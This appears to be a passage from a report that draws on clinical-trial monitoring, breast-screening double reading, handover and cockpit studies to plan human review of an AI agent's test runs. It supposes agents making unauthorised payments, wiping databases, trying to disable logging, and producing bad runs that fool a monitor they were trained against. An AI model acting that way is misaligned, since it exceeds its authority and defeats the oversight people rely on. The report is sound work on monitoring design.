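Four studies provide most of the evidence. In the table, "major finding" means a serious breach of a trial's rules, such as enrolling an ineligible patient.

| Study | Comparison | Analysed | Major findings | Uncertainty (95% unless stated) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | Full or risk-based checking | 156 sites, 1,618 patients | 64% of patients with full checking, 59% with risk-based | Full checking lowers the share by 8 points at most | Full checking took 2.7 times as long on site |
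| OPTIMON | Full or risk-based checking | 68 sites, 759 patients | 34% of patients with full checking, 40% with risk-based | Risk-based checking up to 22% worse (one-sided limit) | Full checking cost 3.4 times as much |
| TEMPER | Visits to sites with or without warning signs | 63 sites, 84 visits | 88% of visits with warning signs, 81% without | Difference between −8 and 23 points | Not reported |
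| START substudy | Annual visits or none | 196 sites, 4,371 patients | 6.4% of patients with visits, 3.8% without | Odds ratio between 1.1 and 2.7 | Visits cost $2.0 million |

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports on ADAMON, which randomised 213 sites in 11 academic trials to full or reduced monitoring. Under full monitoring, monitors verified every entry for every patient. Under the reduced plan for trials of intermediate risk, a monitor visited each site after it had recruited one or two patients and judged whether it had noticeable problems. Monitors then verified key data for at least half of the patients at sites with problems and at least a fifth at other sites. They also checked every patient's consent form and verified all of one patient's data at each site to look for repeated mistakes. Sites on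 the reduced plan in low-risk trials had a single visit.

Independent auditors, who did not know which plan a site had followed, then looked for major breaches of the rules on consent, eligibility, treatment, measuring outcomes and reporting serious adverse events. They did not count breaches that monitoring had already corrected. After the researchers adjusted for differences between trials and sites, the two plans performed almost identically.

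That may mean that reduced checking is good enough, or that full checking achieves little. ADAMON suggests that the second explanation is at least partly true. Even when monitors had verified everything, nearly two-thirds of patients had a major finding. Sites did no better with later patients than with earlier ones, so there was no sign that either plan prevented breaches. Brosteanu and colleagues blame many of the breaches on needlessly complicated trial rules. An agent trial could likewise find that reading some of the transcripts works as well as reading all of them, but this would not show that partial reading is adequate if a full reading missed most of the problems.

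Consent forms were the only area that allowed a case-by-case comparison of monitors and auditors. Of the 508 cases in which either group reported a problem, monitors had reported 432, or 85%. In 134 of those 432, the problem was still there when the auditors arrived. An agent trial therefore has to staff the work of getting problems fixed separately from the work of finding them.

OPTIMON, a French study of 22 research projects, gave less support to reduced checking. Klatte describes it in a doctoral thesis that includes a 2021 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept reduced checking if it was at most 11% worse. They estimated that it was 8% worse, but it could have been as much as 22% worse, so they could not show that it was good enough. They also did not show that it was worse.

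The biggest gap was in eligibility, where 12% of patients had a major problem under the reduced plan, compared with 6% under full checking. Major consent problems were less common under the reduced plan (7%) than under full checking (10%), probably because the reduced plan included a targeted check in which staff reviewed signatures remotely with a specially designed form.

Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combines the two studies and estimates that the risk of a major finding under reduced checking is 1.03 times the risk under full checking (95% interval 0.81 to 1.33). The reviewers are moderately certain that reduced checking is no worse. But the interval allows for a third more patients with major problems, and Klatte accepts that formally showing reduced checking is no worse would need more studies.

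Both reduced plans also kept central monitoring of every site. ADAMON excluded high-risk trials because its method required nearly full checking in them anyway.

### Choosing which sites to visit

*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) tested a way to choose which sites to visit when monitors can't visit them all. In three large cancer trials, central office staff scored each site on 10 to 17 warning signs, or triggers, such as having more than 5% of its data missing or in question. For each high-scoring site they visited, monitors also visited a low-scoring one that had recruited a similar number of patients over a similar period. The study, called TEMPER, measured how many visits found a major or critical problem that the central office did not already know about. Critical problems were those that might seriously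 affect patients or cast doubt on key data.

In the first analysis, the warning signs hardly separated high-scoring sites from low-scoring ones. Many of the findings concerned re-consent, in which patients sign again after a change such as a newly discovered side effect. A review committee that did not know which sites had high scores had recommended a second analysis without these findings. In that analysis, 86% of high-scoring sites and 60% of low-scoring ones had serious problems, a difference of 26 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 44). The warning signs therefore had some predictive value, but most of the sites they did not flag also had serious problems.

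The invented agent trial assumed that an automated monitor flagged 100 runs, including 8 of the 10 bad ones. In TEMPER's second analysis, the odds of a finding were about four times as high at high-scoring sites. A monitor that distinguished bad runs from good ones only that well would flag about 3 of the 10 bad runs, and a reviewer would catch about 2 of those 3. TEMPER's method is also a good way to test such a monitor. For every flagged run, reviewers would also read an unflagged run of the same kind.

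Plausible warning signs often failed to predict problems. High recruitment and late forms, both common triggers, were not clear predictors. Slow replies to queries, departures from the protocol and a "general concern" among central staff were modest ones. Central statistics predicted problems much better in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (2015), a study within one international trial. According to Klatte, monitors found major problems at 11 of the 12 sites that the statistics had picked out, compared with 2 of the 9 that regional staff had suspected. This is encouraging, but there were too few sites for it to be conclusive. Pooling the study with TEMPER gives a risk ratio of 1.83 with an interval from 0.51 to 6.55, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

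A project's overall risk rating may be a poor guide to where its errors are. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* covers 43 studies and reports fewer findings in the high-risk ones, perhaps because their organisers planned them more carefully. High-risk work is still worth checking closely, even when it goes wrong less often, because an error there would do the most damage.

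### What routine visits add

The START substudy took place within an HIV trial in 34 countries. All sites had central monitoring, and their own staff checked records twice a year. About half also received an annual visit from an outside monitor. Nobody audited the sites independently afterwards, so the substudy can't show how many problems went unnoticed.

The visited sites had more recorded problems. They recorded 12 cases of ineligible patients in the trial, compared with 1 at the other sites, although the visited sites' own staff first spotted 38% of these cases. But the most common consent problem was a missing signature page, and follow-up found nobody who had joined without proper consent. According to Cochrane, none of the problems missed without visits seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

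If half the patients were in each group, about 57 more patients had a recorded major problem at the visited sites, and the visits cost roughly $36,000 for each additional patient. That is a lot to spend on finding a problem such as a missing page. The visits may also have had benefits that the substudy did not count. *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, a later analysis of TEMPER, says that visits build rapport and train site staff. According to Klatte, the same analysis estimated that central processes could in theory have prevented or detected 98% of what TEMPER's monitors found.

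### Checking every entry

Source data verification can take up to 25% of a sponsor's trial budget, according to Klatte. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, put the maximum at 30%. They also describe a trial of 11 treatments in patients with severe COVID-19 that unintentionally tested the value of verification. Monitors could not visit during the pandemic, so site staff filled in a short daily checklist of complications. After all the treatment groups had closed, a government funder asked for verification anyway.

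Monitors checked 340,532 entries for 333 of the 1,111 patients, and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, which is about 50 hours for each changed entry. The changes moved nine patients' recovery dates, typically by two days, and did not alter any conclusion about a drug. However, the sites and monitors had chosen which patients to verify, and the researchers had designed the system they were judging.

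The 0.36% error rate also understates how often important data were wrong, because most entries in a trial are routine. Verification found two adverse events that nobody had recorded anywhere, one of them a serious gastrointestinal bleed. Together they made up about 1% of the adverse events among the patients checked. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports a larger gap in another cancer trial. A quality check found errors in only 0.47% of key entries, but most of these errors concerned serious adverse events, and they affected 5% of such events. Verification may also matter more for critical data generally. *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits* reports that 2.1% of critical entries had errors that only source data verification could detect.

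Agent transcripts have the same problem on a larger scale. If each run in the invented trial had 200 steps, the ten serious actions would be 0.005% of all steps, and a per-step error rate would make the agent look almost perfect.

Checking less can also create work for someone else. In the MONITORING study, which Klatte describes, staff at a French hospital verified the records of 126 patients in two ways. Verifying only the key data cut the monitors' time from 317 hours to 140. But data managers then had 587 more questions to resolve, which took an estimated 294 hours, and the total cost rose by €3,081. Klatte expects some of this extra work to disappear with experience. If an agent trial cuts first readings, the people running it should still count the hours engineers spend on unclear reports.

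### Which agent errors resemble these

The clinical evidence applies best to mistakes that an agent makes often. In ADAMON, monitors reported problems in 62% of the patients they checked under the full plan and 64% of those under the reduced plan, so checking a sample found problems at about the same rate as checking everyone. This supports using sampled audits to find an agent's frequent errors, such as skipping a required check. These errors appear in the transcript, and developers can fix them before release.

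ADAMON's reduced plan is also a better model than a plain random sample. For agents, reviewers would read the first one or two runs of each type of task in full, sample lightly after that, and read more wherever problems appeared. Software logs may be easier to check than hospital records, which staff often copy by hand. At the COVID-19 trial's sites that began transferring some data automatically, the error rate was 0.37% before the change and 0.29% afterwards.

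The comparison does not hold for rare actions. Cutting reading time by ADAMON's factor of 2.7 would reduce the invented trial's 250 hours to about 93, enough to read 370 runs. If the organisers chose those runs at random, the reader would catch an average of about 2.6 of the ten serious actions instead of 7. Reduced checking did well in ADAMON partly because problems were so common that checking a handful of patients would usually reveal some.

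The ADAMON auditors also ignored corrected breaches, which makes sense for a late report or an unsigned form but not for a wiped database.

One of ADAMON's less prominent results runs against its main conclusion. Auditors found 23 serious adverse events that sites had never reported among the 755 patients under full checking, and 50 among the 863 under reduced checking. Full checking seems to have led sites to report some events late that they would otherwise not have reported at all. These are raw counts, so differences between sites could explain the gap. Still, the unreported events are the closest thing in the study to a rare and serious failure.

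A more basic difference is that the patients in all these studies had doctors and nurses, who continued to care for them when monitors' visits to check the paperwork were cut. In an agent trial, the reviewer may be the only person watching. The fair equivalent of these studies would be to read fewer transcripts while a person still approved every payment and deletion. The studies don't support requiring approval for only a sample of those actions.

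### Who may stop the trial

Under the protocol for an HIV study, *Triggered Escalating Real-Time Adherence Intervention to Promote Rapid HIV Viral Suppression*, an independent committee recommends whether the study should continue, change or stop. A clinical monitor who finds something alarming does not usually decide whether a trial continues.

The COVID-19 trial had two oversight bodies. A safety group of intensive care doctors met for about two hours a week to review all deaths and serious adverse events. Its two chairs had no other role in the trial, but its members included the lead investigators for the drugs under test. The chairs were each paid about $21,500 a year, and Abbasi and colleagues point out that they cost far less than the later verification. A separate monitoring committee, chaired by outside doctors, met every two weeks to review the combined results and the safety group's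 advice, then made recommendations to the sponsor.

An agent trial could borrow this arrangement to help reviewers who notice a breach but are reluctant to halt an expensive project, a problem that the laboratory experiments on pairs could not test. Reporting to outsiders with no stake in the launch date should be easier than confronting the agent's developers. The arrangement also gives named people the duty to decide, which counteracts diffusion of responsibility. This is only a plausible argument, since none of the eight studies in the Cochrane review tested whether such committees make better decisions.

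The clinical model also needs changes. A committee on a two-week timetable, half the length of the invented trial, would be too slow to stop an agent that is misbehaving. The reviewer on duty needs the power to pause a run immediately, and the committee can then decide whether the trial resumes. Clinical committees also generally only advise, so the sponsor can disagree. If the sponsor is the company that wants to release the agent, the trial's organisers should agree beforehand whether the committee's decision is binding.

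Reviewers of an agent trial need to agree on what would justify stopping it. A medical committee can compare patients on a new drug with a control group, but an agent trial may have no equivalent, so a count of three unauthorised actions would be hard to interpret. One COVID-19 trial closed ten of its treatment groups because they met conditions for futility that the researchers had set in advance. For an agent, the conditions for stopping might include any attempt to disable logging, or a second unauthorised payment after a supposed fix.

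Some trials have no committee. *Intravenous acetaminophen with morphine versus intravenous morphine alone for acute pain* went without one because the patients were not especially vulnerable and nothing suggested that the treatment would be toxic. It still had regular visits by an independent monitor. A trial of an AI agent could reasonably use the same lighter arrangement if the agent is in a sealed test environment, but not if it has access to real accounts.

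## Hospital and security studies of second readers, long sessions and handovers

Breast screening resembles transcript review because trained people search a long series of records for a problem that appears in fewer than one in a hundred. In England two readers examine every woman's mammograms. They usually go through a batch in the same order, so if both tire towards the end, both read the same women's mammograms when they are least accurate. If one reader started from the other end, each would be fresh for the cases the other reached last, and the change would take almost no extra effort.

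*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial called CO-OPS, which tested whether two readers find more cancers when they see a batch in opposite orders. For a year at each of 46 screening centres, software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and in 0.87% when they matched, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% interval −0.02 to 0.04). The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, which is above that interval.

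Reversing the order probably failed because there was little fatigue to offset. A reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first (odds ratio 0.987, interval 0.929 to 1.048). Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes. Over that time, the interval allows for a fall of up to 7%, but not the 10% that laboratory watchers lost in their first half hour. Readers wanted to recall 6.4% of women for further tests at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the 40th case. Laboratory watchers also become more reluctant to raise an alarm over time, but the readers' lower recall rate seems to have come mostly from fewer false alarms.

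### Two hours without a break

Many readers work through several short batches in a row. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's records to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which takes most of them more than two hours. They found no significant fall in detection. Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start and 3.24% by the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The researchers recommend letting readers choose how long to work.

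Their estimate is less reassuring than "no significant fall" suggests. The odds ratio is 0.998 for every five extra cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of roughly a fifth to a rise of 3%. The same paper describes a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%. The English estimate over 100 cases is a fall of about 4%, so the two countries' results are closer than their headline findings suggest.

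The vigilance decrement looks small in the first two hours for people who read still images at their own pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that a mammogram stays on the screen, that readers choose when to rest, and that they care about finding cancer. Transcript readers share the first two advantages, but someone watching a live agent has neither, so the laboratory experiments are still the better guide for that job. Field evidence on live watching is thin. The researchers counted 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four real-world studies. Of the two on radar, a brief wartime report found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, and the other found none among 16 operators.

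A mammogram reader also makes more than a hundred decisions in two hours, while a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each transcript makes eight. The screening results can't show whether a reviewer stays attentive throughout a long transcript.

### Time limits for airport screeners

The European Union's 2015 aviation security rules limit how long a screener may look at X-ray images of baggage without a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues give the limit as 20 to 30 minutes, and cite British guidance that recommends a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening laboratories. The evidence for such limits comes mostly from laboratory experiments, starting with Mackworth's, which led him to advise keeping watch for no more than half an hour at a time.

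The only field study of baggage screening they found compared screeners who kept to their usual 20-minute limit with others who could work for up to an hour and rest when they chose. The two groups did not differ in the percentage of simulated threats they detected. With 22 screeners, the study was too small to show that the limit is unnecessary, and detection started to fall over time when bags arrived quickly. The pace of the work may therefore matter as much as session length. A person watching several fast agents live should probably have the 20-minute limit, but applying it to someone reading transcripts would interrupt the work for little benefit.

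Airports can make such comparisons because they test screeners with planted images. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports insert stored images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, tell screeners whether they spotted them, and use the results to measure performance. An agent trial could test its own shift length in the same way by planting failures at known times.

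### What a second reader finds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) measured what the second reader contributed, using a year of data from 33 English centres. Of 7,055 cancers, only the second reader spotted 627, or 8.9%. If the centres had recalled every woman either reader flagged, the recall rate would have been 6.19%, compared with 4.76% for the first reader alone. A third reader or a small group settled disagreements, which brought the rate down to 4.08%. Compared with the first reader alone, the full process found about 10% more cancers and produced about 6,000 fewer false alarms.

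Arbitration takes little time because readers seldom disagree. In CO-OPS, they disagreed on about 3.5% of women. In the invented trial, two reviewers working independently would disagree on roughly 100 of the 1,000 runs, nearly all of them harmless, and a third person could read those in 25 hours. However, the screening figures don't include how many real cancers the arbitrators dismissed, and a trial lead who breaks ties could dismiss real problems in the same way.

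The CO-OPS records also give a rough check on the assumption of high dependence. About 19% of all cancers were found only through symptoms in the three years after screening. If all of those were already visible on the mammogram, the second reader caught only 28% of the cancers the first missed, and dependence was about 60%. The 60% is an upper limit, because some tumours had not yet grown at the time of screening. Still, the 50% used for cautious planning doesn't look too pessimistic.

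The extra cancers were smaller and of lower grade on average, so finding them may have helped patients less than finding typical cancers would. The same reasoning doesn't apply to agents, because an action that takes up one line of a transcript, such as sending an email to the wrong address, can be as harmful as any other.

A smaller study, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, compared three plans for 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137. The third plan, which gave a second reading only to women attending for the first time, found 138, just one more than single reading. Chance could explain much of these small differences, but a sensible-looking rule for choosing which cases get a second reader can evidently miss most of the benefit.

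### Seeing the first reader's opinion

Some English breast screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second reader and others don't. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two practices in 1,119,191 women from CO-OPS. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader recalled 2.3% of women either way.

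That last figure is encouraging for unblinded review. In Cymek's experiment with simulated mammograms, people seemed reluctant to mark anything their partner had left unmarked. The professional readers showed no sign of this, although a colleague's flag did sway them.

Cancer detection rates were similar with and without blinding, at 0.88% and 0.86%. Centres that used blinding recalled slightly fewer women, but so did their first readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, so the centres probably differed in other ways too. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study without arbitration, in which screening caught 83% of cancers with blinding and 76% without it, but blinding also led to more biopsies that found no cancer.

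*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases at a Scottish centre where the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The researchers found no link between agreement and cancers detected, but 81 pairs of readers shared 712 cancers, about nine per pair, which is too few to rule one out. They suggest that newly qualified readers could learn by reading second and seeing the first opinion. In an agent trial, it seems safer for the junior reviewer to read first and a senior one second, because the senior reviewer has less reason to defer.

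### Letting software choose the cases

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way to screen mammograms with fewer double readings. An AI system scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, two radiologists read each case that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every case without AI.

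Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, on cancers that appeared between screenings, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
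|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Later cancers that screening had not found, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in later cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not substantially worse.

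MASAI can't separate the effect of choosing which cases get a second reader from the effect of highlighting suspicious areas, and the highlighting may explain many of the extra cancers found. It also isn't evidence for sampled audits, because a radiologist read every case. The nearest equivalent in the invented trial is to have one reader review every run and a second review the runs the monitor flags. At MASAI's rate of 1.15 readings per case, that takes about 290 hours, compared with 500 for reading every run twice.

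An automated monitor for agents may not do as well. In Norwegian data, the AI version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that readers had found at screening, but to only 45% of those that appeared later. A monitor tested on problems that people have already caught may likewise seem much better at finding missed problems than it really is. And unlike tumours, which don't adapt to screening software, an agent trained against a monitor may end up with bad runs that score well.

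Software can also replace the second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09).

### Double checks that aren't

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says what the answer should be and asks the second to confirm it. Independent and primed checks differ in the same way as blinded and unblinded review.

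Research on whether double checks prevent errors is weak. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not define independent checking or did not measure whether nurses did it, so they may have compared single checks with double checks that were not fully independent.

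Staff can also skip most of a check while believing they have done it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the other steps. A second reviewer in an agent trial could likewise approve after skipping most of the check, and the trial's records would not show this unless the software also logged what the reviewer opened.

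People may check more carefully when they have less to check. *Medical error in neonatal units* reports, from a survey of Italian units, that double-checking preparation only for high-risk drugs detected errors more effectively than double-checking it for every drug. This is only suggestive, since units that limit their checks may differ in other ways, but it is consistent with reserving second reviewers for high-risk agent actions such as payments and deletions.

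### Long shifts and night work

Mammogram readers can stop when they like, but someone on a fixed shift can't. *Modelling the Relationship between the Nature of Work Factors and Driving Performance* summarises earlier findings on how the risk of accidents at work varies with the roster:

| Shift | Compared with | Rise in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon or evening | Morning | 18% |
| Night | Morning | 30% |
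| Second, third and fourth night in a row | First night | 6%, 17% and 36% |
| Second, third and fourth day in a row | First day | 2%, 7% and 17% |
| 10 hours | 8 hours | 13% |
| 12 hours | 8 hours | 27% |

*Rostering in Air Traffic Control* attributes the same figures for consecutive days to a five-study review co-written by Folkard, a specialist in shift work.

*Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* compared hospital employees with themselves on different days. It found no increase in injuries during night shifts (odds ratio 0.98), but injuries did rise on shifts of 12 hours or more (1.23) and on the shift after a night shift (1.33). The two sources agree about long shifts but not night shifts, so the finding on long shifts is the safest to use.

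All these figures count accidents and injuries. A tired reviewer may miss a strange command, but nobody has shown that such misses rise by the same percentages. The figures are still a reason to keep shifts to eight hours and avoid long runs of nights. A trial that can stop overnight doesn't need night shifts.

### What gets lost at a handover

Covering a post around the clock takes 21 handovers a week with eight-hour shifts and 14 with twelve-hour shifts, so the shorter shifts are worthwhile only if a handover does little harm.

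Anaesthetists sometimes hand over to a colleague during an operation, as reviewers might during a run. In *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) pooled 14 studies and found that patients whose anaesthetist changed had a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications (interval 23% to 69%). One of those studies, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, followed 102,156 heart surgery patients in Ontario and found more deaths after handovers, both at 30 days and at one year.

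But 13 of the 14 studies used past hospital records, and difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift. Most of the researchers adjusted for the length of the operation and the patient's health, but these may not capture everything that makes an operation difficult.

The remaining study, the German HandiCAP trial of 2022, avoided this problem by assigning handovers at random. Its patients were adults in poor health having major operations expected to last at least two hours, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials. Among 1,772 patients, those with a handover had slightly lower odds of death, readmission or a serious complication within 30 days (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.72 to 1.10). That result is hard to reconcile with a 44% increase. HandiCAP is the only randomised trial of the 14 studies and deserves more weight than the other 13 together. It shows that a handover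 between qualified people need not harm the patient. But an incoming anaesthetist can see the patient and the monitors, while a reviewer taking over may have to look 200 steps back in the transcript to find the cause of an agent's odd behaviour.

A good handover can be taught. In a programme called I-PASS, doctors pass on how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, and what might go wrong, and the receiver repeats the main points back. After Starmer and colleagues introduced it in nine training programmes for hospital doctors in the United States and Canada, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. The same paper says the hard part is getting staff to keep using it, and cites a hospital where an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%.

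Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better results for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine aspects of handover quality had improved after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications had not changed significantly. Those outcomes have many causes besides a poor handover, so a real benefit could be hard to detect.

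The I-PASS handover protocol needs little change for reviewing agents. The outgoing reviewer says how worrying each run is, what the agent has done, which approvals are pending and what to watch for, and the incoming reviewer repeats it back.

### When to change reviewers

A change of reviewer loses more information when more runs are unfinished. A reviewer watching one agent can hand over between runs and lose almost nothing. With eight agents, the theoretical maximum in the invented trial, the reviewer may have eight unfinished runs to explain, and the five minutes allowed in the cost table leave less than 40 seconds for each.

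At a more realistic three minutes per run, each handover occupies two people for 24 minutes. Changing reviewers every two hours would then add 100 hours to the 250 hours of monitoring, while changing every eight hours would add about 25. Two-hour shifts would have to catch many more problems to justify the difference, and the screening data give little reason to expect that when reviewers can rest as needed.

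Live monitors need rest, but they can take a break without a handover. In one of the studies that Zou and colleagues pooled, covering 140,754 operations, patients did slightly better when the anaesthetist took a break and came back (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.89 to 0.98). This may be because easier operations leave more time for breaks. Even so, a reviewer who returns already knows the runs, and unlike surgeons, trial staff can pause the agent until the reviewer is back.

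## Two-person crews in aircraft and test vehicles

In the laboratory experiments, partners of equal rank only had to click on a fault. An airline copilot may have to tell the captain, out loud, that the captain is making a mistake. Airlines have trained crews to do this for more than forty years, so they are a good example of how well pairs work when speaking up is part of the job.

### Teaching crews to speak up

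In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel but did not make clear how little was left. Ten people died. NASA held a workshop on accidents of this kind in 1979, and United began one of the first training programmes in 1981. Airlines now call this training crew resource management, or CRM.

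In a two-pilot crew, one pilot flies while the other monitors the aircraft's position, its systems and the flying pilot's actions. The two often swap roles on the next flight. In crew resource management (CRM) training, pilots learn to divide up the work, share what they know and challenge each other's mistakes.

In 2006, Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 published accounts of CRM training, some from outside aviation. Trainees generally liked the training, but its effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether it made organisations safer. In 2008, O'Connor and colleagues pooled the results of evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

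Neither review shows that CRM prevents accidents. Airline accidents are so rare that comparing trained and untrained crews would take very many flights, and few airlines now have untrained crews to compare. Evaluators therefore tend to measure whether people say they would challenge a captain, or whether they do so in a simulator when they know someone is assessing them. Organisers of an agent trial can measure results more directly by planting failures and counting how many of them the reviewers report.

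### Sixty flights from the spare seat

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes what crews do on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the airline's procedures, however small. He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Crews had so many chances to deviate that they probably did so less than 1% of the time.

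| Type of deviation | Number | Share that someone corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Flying and operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

The pilot at fault made 17% of the corrections, the other pilot made 63%, and air traffic controllers and other people made most of the rest. The other pilot therefore corrected only about 11% of all deviations, far below the 70% detection rate in the invented trial.

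That 11% shouldn't replace the 70%, because many of the deviations were trivial. In 137 cases, the monitoring pilot failed to announce that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, or did so only after an automatic chime. Pilots did better on more noticeable errors, correcting 14 of 18 mistakes in setting the autopilot's control panel and 32 of 62 in setting up other systems. Other researchers have reported higher rates, 36% on airline flights and 63% in a simulator, but Dismukes and Berman think their own study counted more minor deviations. They also had only one observer on each flight, so they could not check how reliable the observations were.

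The low rate for monitoring is more worrying. When one pilot skipped a required verification, someone corrected it in only 1 of 113 cases. A skipped check usually has no visible effect, because the setting was right anyway. The researchers looked for consequences on 31 flights and saw none from 89% of the deviations. Similarly, a second reader who skims a well-behaved agent's runs will usually reach the right verdict, so nobody finds out about the skimming until a bad run gets through.

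Two people can also miss the same thing repeatedly. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus took off with the cabin pressure control set to manual, apparently left that way after maintenance work. They missed the wrong setting in their preflight procedures and again in two later checklists, then passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. The pilots probably missed it each time because they expected it to be right, which Dismukes and Berman call "looking without seeing". Pointing to each item while checking it may help. An agent reviewer could similarly mark the line of the transcript that gives permission for a payment.

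### When both pilots let a rule slide

Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and correctly set up by a certain height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet. On nine of the 60 flights, the aircraft did not meet these conditions in time. One crew abandoned the landing, but the other eight continued. All eight had the aircraft under control before touching down, although one did not until 200 feet and landed too far along the runway.

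The rule was clear, both pilots knew it, and either could have spoken up. Dismukes and Berman suggest that monitoring pilots may have stayed silent because they thought their colleague was already fixing the problem, or because they didn't want to distract someone who was overloaded. Airlines may also tell pilots to obey the rule while pressing them to save fuel and arrive on time.

Writing down the conditions for stopping an agent trial may therefore not be enough. If the rule is to stop after a second unauthorised payment, two reviewers might agree that the second one hardly counts, particularly in the week before launch. It would be safer for the software to pause the agent when a condition is met, so that somebody has to justify restarting it.

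### Rank in a pair

When monitoring, first officers corrected 12.1% of captains' deviations, while captains corrected 27.9% of first officers' deviations. First officers in their first year in that job and aircraft type made no more deviations than others, but captains may still notice more because they have flown for longer.

First officers may have missed more mistakes, or they may have noticed just as many and kept quiet. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, say they could not tell which while observing from the cockpit's spare seat, because a pilot who sees a mistake and says nothing looks the same as one who never saw it.

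Simulator studies cited by Dismukes and Berman suggest that part of the gap arises because pilots don't speak up about errors they notice. Captains tended to correct first officers with commands, while first officers tended to drop hints and were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. When pilots of either rank didn't challenge an error, they most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. The second most common reason was that they hadn't noticed it.

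Suppose that a junior reviewer in the invented trial reads after a senior one and that their misses are independent. The senior reviewer misses 3 of the 10 serious actions, and the junior notices 2.1 of those. Suppose also that the whole gap in the cockpit came from silence and that the same gap applies here. The junior would then report only 43% as many as a senior colleague, or about 0.9, and each extra catch would take about 275 hours instead of 119. This case is pessimistic, but it is another reason to have the junior reviewer read first.

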